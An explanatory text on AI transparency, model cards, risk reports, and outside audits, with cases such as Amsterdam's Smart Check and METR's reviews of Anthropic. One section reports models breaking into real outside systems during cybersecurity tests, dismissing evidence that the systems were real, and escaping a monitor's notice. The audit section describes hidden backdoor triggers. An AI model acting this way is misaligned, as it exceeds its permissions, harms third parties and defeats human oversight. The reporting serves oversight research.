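Even a fairly good reviewer may improve the accuracy of a model's flags only slightly. Suppose 120 of 1,000 flags are right, and a reviewer throws out 30 percent of the false ones and mistakenly throws out 10 percent of the right ones. That leaves 108 correct flags and 616 false ones, so the share that is right rises from 12 to 15 percent. A reviewer who sees only the flags also can't catch missed cases, which were the original sepsis model's most dangerous errors.

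Green wants institutions to take over much of the burden of oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review the justification and the evidence before the agency adopted the algorithm. His argument means that an agency should test the person and the model together. It could mix cases with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. His argument doesn't show that a model should decide alone, since a person may know something that isn't in the data.

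### Changes after launch

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. This can happen through distribution shift, when the cases a model is used on differ from those in its training data. The networks for diabetic eye disease made errors on images from the new type of camera for this reason, and a recession would cause the same problem for the bank's loan model. Dutta and colleagues looked for a weekly decline in the revised sepsis model's performance and found none, but their study lasted less than six months.

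The model may also cause the change. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor orders both a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs begin to fail. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can make the patient count as a case and the alert count as correct. But if an alert leads to treatment that prevents organ failure, the patient never meets the definition and the alert counts as false.

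Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the first effect may have inflated their results, but they found that sepsis rates didn't change after the new model arrived, which suggests the effect was small. Running the model silently avoids both problems, but the four health systems in their study already relied on sepsis alerts and couldn't turn them off.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

People affected by a model need recourse, meaning a way to learn that it was involved, correct the data it used and have the decision changed. A patient whose sepsis goes unflagged can't do any of this in time, so the hospital has to look for missed cases itself. Welfare recipients can object, but often only after they have been harmed. In the Netherlands, an algorithm played a leading role in a scandal that led the government to resign. The authorities had falsely accused tens of thousands of families of childcare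 benefit fraud, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts.

Amsterdam set out to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to assess each welfare application and flag those worth investigating. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. It hired consultants, tested for bias and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project. When Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for code and documents in 2023, the city handed them over at once. The newsroom published its findings in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

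The model was an explainable boosting machine, one of the readable kinds that did well in Billa and colleagues' comparison. It used 15 inputs, none of which stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system, describes a process in which one city employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide, after training meant to prevent automation bias. An applicant who eventually received the benefit would have no refusal to appeal, even if investigators had demanded her bank statements and visited her home.

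Before using the model, the city tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners. By another measure it did worse for Dutch citizens, because 39.6 percent of their flags were wrong, compared with 33.3 percent for everyone else. As with COMPAS, the city had to choose which of these two measures to equalise. It chose the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it considered a needless investigation a harm in itself.

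The city then retrained the model with different weights for past cases. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants, and it did the reverse for the rest. The difference between the two groups almost disappeared, but the model became less fair to full-time parents.

In mid-2023, the city tried the new version on all incoming applications. This pilot produced results that the earlier tests had not:

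- The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men.
- The number of investigations rose instead of falling.
- An investigation was hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

The city stopped the pilot that year and gave up the whole project in the autumn of 2024.

A difference in base rates probably explains the extra investigations. The city had trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of recipients. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model on Dutch applicants imply a sensitivity of about 44 percent and a specificity of about 74 percent. In that data, 47 percent of Dutch applications deserved investigation, and 60 percent of the flags were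 right. If only 7 percent deserved it, about 11 percent of the flags would be right by the PPV formula. Nobody knows the true share, since 7 percent is only what caseworkers flagged, but the 60 percent figure is clearly too high for actual use.

Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would easily have solved this problem, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. The pilot's design made this harder, because Smart Check completely replaced the old process and the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. Smart Check's register entry now marks the system "out of use", but still lists as an advantage that the model judges applications better than staff do.

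Some participants and experts think a better version of the model could work, while others think governments shouldn't use such models on welfare applicants at all. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that people can only establish discrimination after it has occurred. If so, a city that goes ahead needs a small trial, a comparison group and a willingness to stop. Amsterdam had a small trial and was willing to stop, but it had no comparison group.

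### When the uses come later

Amsterdam at least knew what Smart Check was for, but the developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't know what its customers will do with it. The bank might start by having a model summarise loan files, then let it email applicants, and later let it refuse loans. Each step makes an error more serious, and the developer isn't involved in any of these decisions.

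An agent is a model that takes actions through tools such as email or a web browser, often over many steps. If a customer can switch ten tools on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Each can come with different instructions and permissions, so no developer can test every setup in advance.

Even the people running a test are sometimes wrong about the context. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during tests. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

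Anthropic first thought the models had simply believed what they read, but it withdrew that explanation in its September account. One model kept dismissing strong evidence that the systems were real. Another recognised that its target was a real company and carried on, assuming it had permission. A third stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real, though in most reruns it continued. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are in place.

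Anthropic had not anticipated any of this in its tests before release. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has since built one, in which the worst of the models took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs and two newer models did so in about a third. But these new tests are simulations, and the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in one. Anthropic says it is an open research problem to build tests that represent how a model behaves in deployment.

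Automated oversight had a weakness much like automation bias. Anthropic gave records of the incidents to a language-model monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness. In the most serious case, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

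The bank can decide what a general-purpose model is able to reach, even though it can't predict everything the model might do. If a model drafts refusals but has no access to the system that sends them, it can't refuse anyone by itself. Anthropic believes working isolation from the internet would have prevented its incidents. The bank would also have to check that its restrictions exist in the software, because the restrictions in Anthropic's tests existed only in the instructions.

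## What developers publish about their models

Before the bank connects a language model to its files or email, it can read what the developer has published about the model. One common form is the model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, tests and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a card of one or two pages with nine sections.

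### The nine sections of a model card

| Section | What the developer writes there | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact | How it works |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid | Use |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may change the results | Evaluation and use |
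| Metrics | Measures, cut-offs and margins of error | Evaluation |
| Evaluation data | Which test data, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them | Evaluation |
| Training data | The same for the training data, if the developer can share it | How it works |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Evaluation |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them | Use |
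| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further tests needed, advice to users | Evaluation and use |

Only two sections of a model card deal with how the model works, and they mostly describe how the developer built it. A card for the bank's loan model could read "logistic regression, trained on 8,000 past loans" and leave out all four weights. Mitchell and colleagues allow this. They don't require developers to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they mention explanation methods such as saliency maps only as an option.

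They ask for much more about evaluation, especially results for combinations of groups. Their example is a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. A model can likewise do well on average for women and for Black people while failing Black women.

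"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists finding cheerful pictures as a suitable use and warns against using the program to judge emotions. The program was much more likely to be wrong when it labelled an older man as smiling than when it labelled anyone else as smiling. The card also notes that the test photographs had no labels for race or skin type, so nobody could check the program's accuracy for those groups. A buyer could act on this information without knowing how the program works internally.

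A second sample card compares the first and fifth versions of a program that rates how toxic an online comment is. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did better, so developers have to update a model's card when they change the model.

Timnit Gebru, who helped create the model card, had proposed a similar document for data with other colleagues, called a datasheet after the documents that electronics makers supply with components. According to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), such documents record what a dataset contains, how people collected and processed it, and why they use it. A datasheet for the bank's records would record that they include only people who received loans.

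### System cards and risk reports

Companies that make large language models now publish much longer documents, such as system cards, which describe a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. A system card typically reports benchmark scores, attempts to get past the safeguards, and tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons and whether it behaves as its developer intends.

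In a risk report, a company assesses its models together and argues that the overall danger is at a particular level. Anthropic issues one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long. It covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The appendices to the February edition cover reasoning that people can't read, monitoring of the company's own use of its models, and protection of the models' parameters against theft. The contents page lists one more appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]".

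These reports contain far more about extreme risks than a two-page card could. But they don't show whether the model summarises loan files correctly, so the bank would still have to test that itself.

### What developers leave blank

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with a full model card, a sparse one or none. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards there and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Buyers therefore tend to find the least information on these topics, although the card format asks for the most detail about them. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) also found a substantial gap between the proposed card and the cards that developers write.

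The Hugging Face study then added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, and found a moderate effect on downloads. This gives developers some reason to write a good card, though a download is weak evidence that anyone has read the card.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies behind large general-purpose models on what they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe its third edition. A company can earn one point for each of 100 indicators:

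- 34 concern what went into the model, such as the five largest sources of each kind of training data, the computing power used and the water consumed.
- 30 concern the model and its release, including test results and whether outsiders can reproduce them.
- 36 concern use, for example which countries the users are in and how the company enforces its rules.

None of these covers how the model arrives at an output. The closest are requests for a description of its architecture or for its parameters.

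| Edition | Average score | Top score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 | Public documents from 10 companies |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 | Reports that 14 companies submitted |
| 2025 | 40.7 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies and the researchers' own searches on 6 others |

Changes in method account for part of these swings. In 2024, companies could publish new facts in the reports they submitted, and each did so for 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, the researchers replaced many of the indicators and added companies that disclosed little. Without the two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, with 14 points each, the 2025 average rises to only 45.5, so the new companies can't account for most of the fall. Among companies scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

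The new indicators could still account for much of those losses, since a company that disclosed as much as before on the old indicators could score lower by doing badly on the new ones. The strongest evidence of decline is that companies have stopped publishing some facts they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it ranked in the top three in 2025.

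Companies disclose least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They usually publish test results, but often without the detail others would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much this overlap has raised the scores.

IBM scored 95 and earned six points that no other company did, so disclosure on this scale appears possible for a business. However, IBM sells mainly to other companies, and firms that do so scored consistently higher than those that sell to the public. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

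The index measures how much a company discloses, not how safe its models are. A company that publishes a risk evaluation earns the point even if the results are alarming.

### The US rule on predictive tools in hospitals

US hospitals briefly had a right to something like a model card. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies software for health records. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that more than 96 percent of hospitals use certified software. In late 2023, ONC completed a rule, HTI-1, that required certified software offering a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes.

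HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the details required about a tool: who developed it and who funded it, what its output means, its intended use, uses to avoid, whether it relies on demographic data, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers had to provide these details in plain language, on the screen or through a link, by the end of 2024. They also had to disclose how they had validated the tool and how well it performed, and to manage its risks.

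A year later, in December 2025, HHS proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove these requirements. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) objected that the government was about to weaken its first transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

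HHS released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. The rule removed only 14 of the 60 certification criteria, instead of the 34 HHS had proposed to remove. But it fully removed the model card and risk management requirements, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so developers must comply with the old rule until then.

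Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the change, summarises both sides. The office said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

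The opponents have the better argument about readers. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert needs to know whether to check the patient, and a list of funders won't help. The committee that decides whether to switch the alerts on needs to know how the developer defined sepsis and which patients it tested the tool on, but may need to read the card only once. The number of clinicians who open a card is therefore a poor measure of its value. A better measure would be whether the cards led hospitals to choose or adjust their tools differently.

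The cost argument is harder to judge because the $1.55 billion HHS expects to save covers the whole rule, including the removal of many requirements unrelated to AI. Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may get them, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

### Whether publication makes anyone accountable

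In *Seeing without Knowing*, first published in 2016, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing a system's parts doesn't amount to understanding it, and that disclosure changes nothing if nobody has the power to act on it. Disclosure can also burden individuals with finding, interpreting and using the information, and an organisation can hide an important fact by releasing it among many others. They recommend examining the whole arrangement of people, rules and software that produces a decision.

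A refused loan applicant, for example, could read the bank's model card, learn that the model does worse for people with seasonal incomes, and still have no way to get her application reconsidered. The bank could meanwhile cite the card as proof of its openness.

The developer also chooses what to include. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy relies on its writer's integrity. They doubted that standards could soon prevent misleading cards, and wanted outside audits and adversarial testing as well. Anthropic says it redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text that wouldn't benefit the public enough to justify publishing it. Readers can't check either judgement, although the outside evaluator METR saw five passages that are missing from the public version of the February report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks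 from automated R&D" section*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised the August edition for revealing alarming facts that Anthropic didn't have to disclose, but only on the presumption that the company is "not silently omitting the worst of it".

Some of the published facts were embarrassing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, ending in April 2026, in safeguards meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A report written only for publicity would probably have left this out, but readers still can't tell from the report what else the company knows.

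The main reply to Ananny and Crawford is that people can check a public claim and hold its author to it. The FTC could act against Workado because the company had advertised a figure that others could check. Outsiders knew to ask about Anthropic's models breaking into outside systems during tests only because the company had disclosed it. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress then sent a follow-up letter asking which models and what period the company's review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Anthropic has since reported a fourth.

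This reply works only if a claim is specific enough to test and someone has the means to do so. Many of the developers in the Transparency Index publish scores that outsiders can't reproduce. Penalties for false claims may even encourage companies to be vague if they can stay silent without consequence. That is a reason to require specific facts, as HTI-1 did.

Records that a developer doesn't control can reveal more than what it publishes. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the share rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 58 percent of the requests that the AI had not. In the program's first three months, the agency that runs Medicare also sent compliance demands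 to four of its six AI vendors without announcing it. These facts became public after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

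## What outside auditors are allowed to see

The bank can't check most of what a language model's developer publishes, but an outside auditor might be able to. How much the bank can rely on that auditor depends largely on what the developer lets the auditor see and publish.

### What makes a check an audit

In *Auditing AI* (2026), Danaé Metaxa and co-authors, writing as the Marquand House Collective, define an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the main claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. An auditor therefore needs a standard to check against. For a loan model, "fair" is too vague to test, so an auditor might instead check whether the model approves equally reliable borrowers at the same rate in every postcode.

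*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) says that auditors should disclose their thresholds and the gaps in their data, because a company can dispute a finding if it can fault the method. Auditors may send inputs to a system, review its code or collect data that real users donate. Donated data are better evidence of what people experience than data from simulated users. Some harms only become visible over many years, so any audit may miss them.

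Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish auditors by their relationship to the organisation. An internal auditor works there, an external auditor is an independent party the organisation hires, and a third-party auditor, such as a regulator or a journalist, neither works there nor takes its money. ProPublica was therefore a third-party auditor of COMPAS. Diakopoulos would rather call a product team's check of its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise.

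Diakopoulos stresses that an audit only produces information. Somebody else has to act on it, and regulators and customers can't act on findings the auditor has no right to publish.

Authors also disagree about whether an audit must examine a system's internals. Metaxa told the University of Pennsylvania's news service that audits study a system "without direct access to the internals" (Scheffler, *Opening AI's black box*, 2026), a description that would make every audit a black-box audit.

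### What queries can't rule out

Casper and colleagues think black-box audits are too weak for systems that could do serious harm. A single query can be enough to prove that a model fails, but auditors can't realistically run enough queries to prove that it never will.

Suppose someone has secretly trained the bank's language model to approve any loan file that contains a particular string of 12 letters and digits. There are about 4.7 billion billion (36¹²) possible strings, so an auditor who tested a million every second would need about 150,000 years to try them all. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs to try, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that guessing is unreliable for finding hidden triggers and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

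With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which small changes to a file push the model towards "approve" and build on them. This is much faster than guessing, though it may still miss a string that has no effect until it is complete.

An auditor who can only send queries also can't tell which part of a product produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that screens its replies. This matters if someone steals the parameters, because the thief gets the model without the filter. An auditor who can switch off the filter, or train the model further, can find out what the model would do without its protections.

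A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Outside-the-box access helps because an auditor who has seen the training data and the developer's own test results can design new tests for the likely weak points.

An auditor with full access may still miss a fault. In AuditBench and Pando, the white-box tools added little to careful questioning, and some made the examiner perform worse. Casper and colleagues have a stronger case for attacks and further training than for tools that interpret a model's activity.

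### Access without a copy of the model

Developers worry that an auditor might leak the model. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. The technical one is "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor sends instructions to the developer's computers, which run them on the model and return the results, while the parameters stay with the company. They say this lets the auditor do everything white-box access allows except copy the parameters. An auditor could also work in a secure research environment, under legal duties like those that already bind auditors in other industries.

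These safeguards protect model parameters better than they protect knowledge. An auditor who reads how a company trains its models will remember some of it, and a published finding may reveal it to competitors. The hard question for outside-the-box access is therefore what the auditor may write afterwards.

### The case for black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that this access has its own advantages. An output undoubtedly comes from the system, while other evidence is less conclusive. Biased training data, for example, may not lead to biased decisions. The same black-box test works on a formula and on a neural network, and it doesn't need redesigning when the developer changes the training method. It is also cheap enough to repeat often, exposes no trade secrets and can cover situations that haven't happened yet.

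An auditor can treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as "the loan model doesn't systematically favour one of two postcodes", and decides in advance how unlikely the evidence must be under that presumption before rejecting it. Suppose the auditor submits 400 pairs of applications that are identical except for the postcode, chosen to resemble the bank's real applicants. The model treats both applications the same in 380 pairs. In the other 20, it refuses only the applicant from postcode A in 16 pairs and only the applicant from postcode B in 4.

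The 20 differing pairs already prove that the postcode can change a decision. The test asks whether the differences lean one way by more than chance. If either direction were equally likely, the probability of 16 or more out of 20 going against postcode A would be

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.6 percent

The numbers in the bracket count the ways to get 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20. An auditor who had set the threshold at 5 percent would reject the presumption. A lower threshold would mean fewer false accusations but let more biased models pass.

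Cen and Alur compare the starting hypothesis to a legal presumption, which decides who carries the burden of proof. If the law presumes that a model is fair, a small test that finds nothing helps the bank. If the law presumes that the model is unfair until the bank shows that any difference is below an agreed limit, a small test hurts the bank because such a test can't provide that proof.

Some supporters of black-box audits accept that black-box access isn't always enough. Auditors can't use it to learn what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and it may not give a harmed person what they need to seek a remedy. But these supporters think auditors often don't need access to everything, partly because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be adapted to every detail of each one.

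The disagreement with Casper and colleagues is mostly about what kind of system the auditor is checking. A loan model processes the auditor's application like anyone else's, but a language model may detect that it is being tested. Its output may then be poor evidence of how it behaves in use, and the auditor needs records of real use or access to the model's internals.

### Three reviews of Anthropic

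METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. The first case here is METR's May review of the February report (METR, 2026). The second is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from 20 October. The third is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

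| | May | 20 October | 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The risk report and other non-public material | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews, over eleven weeks |
| Conclusion | The risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research was very low | The risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July | Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before |
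| Confidence | Agreed with Anthropic, but not on the report's evidence | A best guess | High uncertainty, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible |
| What readers could check | METR's criticisms, against the public report | METR's reasoning, except where it relied on withheld examples | The published figures, but not most of the key evidence |

In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the company's report alone. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

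The October reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than its readers would suppose.

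Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions after the company commented. But even an unused veto makes a review harder to interpret, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows to be published, much as they see only the scores that a developer chooses to publish.

The November assessment was much more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

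Much of the published evidence comes from an index that combines benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

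Readers can examine those numbers, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Another expert might therefore have interpreted it differently, but the public can't see the material to check.

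The access was still useful because it showed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. In the public report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate but suggested a wider margin than the company's own estimate.

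The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold near that value. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public text that Anthropic had probably passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", while Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so. Anthropic's policy defines the term as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. The redacted report therefore contained enough for an outsider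 to challenge the company's conclusion, but not enough to settle the question, because METR's own range includes values well below two.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to what employees have. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

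Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedding evaluators. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But a model can do damage long before then, while it is still inside the company, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to a warning, and testing the model can't show either. Apollo wanted to do this work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument holds for any evaluator.

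In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It said evaluators need expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. It also said they should see the safety information that the company can't publish, and should report their reasoned conclusions.

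According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the six members of the METR team have access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic also gave them computers and a place to work, and it can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. These terms are better than those of the October review, but the November assessment showed that a company without a veto may still be able to remove most of the evidence from a report.

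OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The agreements give assessors some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

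Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An engineer's remark is therefore mainly useful as a lead, which Apollo then has to check against the records it can access.

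### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since they generally treat having lived with or dated the people being audited as a conflict of interest.

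Other critics have attacked some evaluators over their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces shared funders and staff among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which wants AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

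The forum has its own independence standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop a company from rewarding a favourable report with future access.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. None of them could veto the report, but each could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships influenced this design and made METR slower to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

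Cotra (2026) gives the best reply to these critics in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, though it isn't addressed to them. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" safety is premature, because companies' claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra argues that evaluators should instead investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they could judge the reasoning for themselves and notice which evaluators were too friendly to companies.

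This would make METR's social ties matter much less, but only where the evidence is public. The ties matter a great deal in the November assessment, because readers had to rely on METR's judgement for most of the strongest evidence.

METR's record doesn't settle the dispute either. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which a captured evaluator would have little reason to do. Yet in its three reviews of the risk reports described here, it accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was low. That could mean Anthropic was right or METR was too lenient.

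Gyges's point about staff is easier to fix than the one about authority. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which could pay for more investigators. But banks can't send their supervisors away when they dislike a finding, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can embarrass the company but can't order it to do anything.

### The White House accord

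On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, they made a broader promise to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

Anthropic's terms for METR and OpenAI's four agreements followed within two months. These evaluators had to start work without shared technical standards for managing the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra thinks the industry will probably need to develop such standards.

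A company's promise to work with an auditor doesn't settle whether the auditor can query the system, inspect its parameters or read internal records, or whether the company may redact the findings. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, though he thinks the agreements break Altman's earlier pledge. An auditor hired by the company still counts as external in Cen and Alur's sense, but has an incentive to keep the company as a client unless somebody else pays or chooses the auditor.

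## When the law entitles someone to an answer

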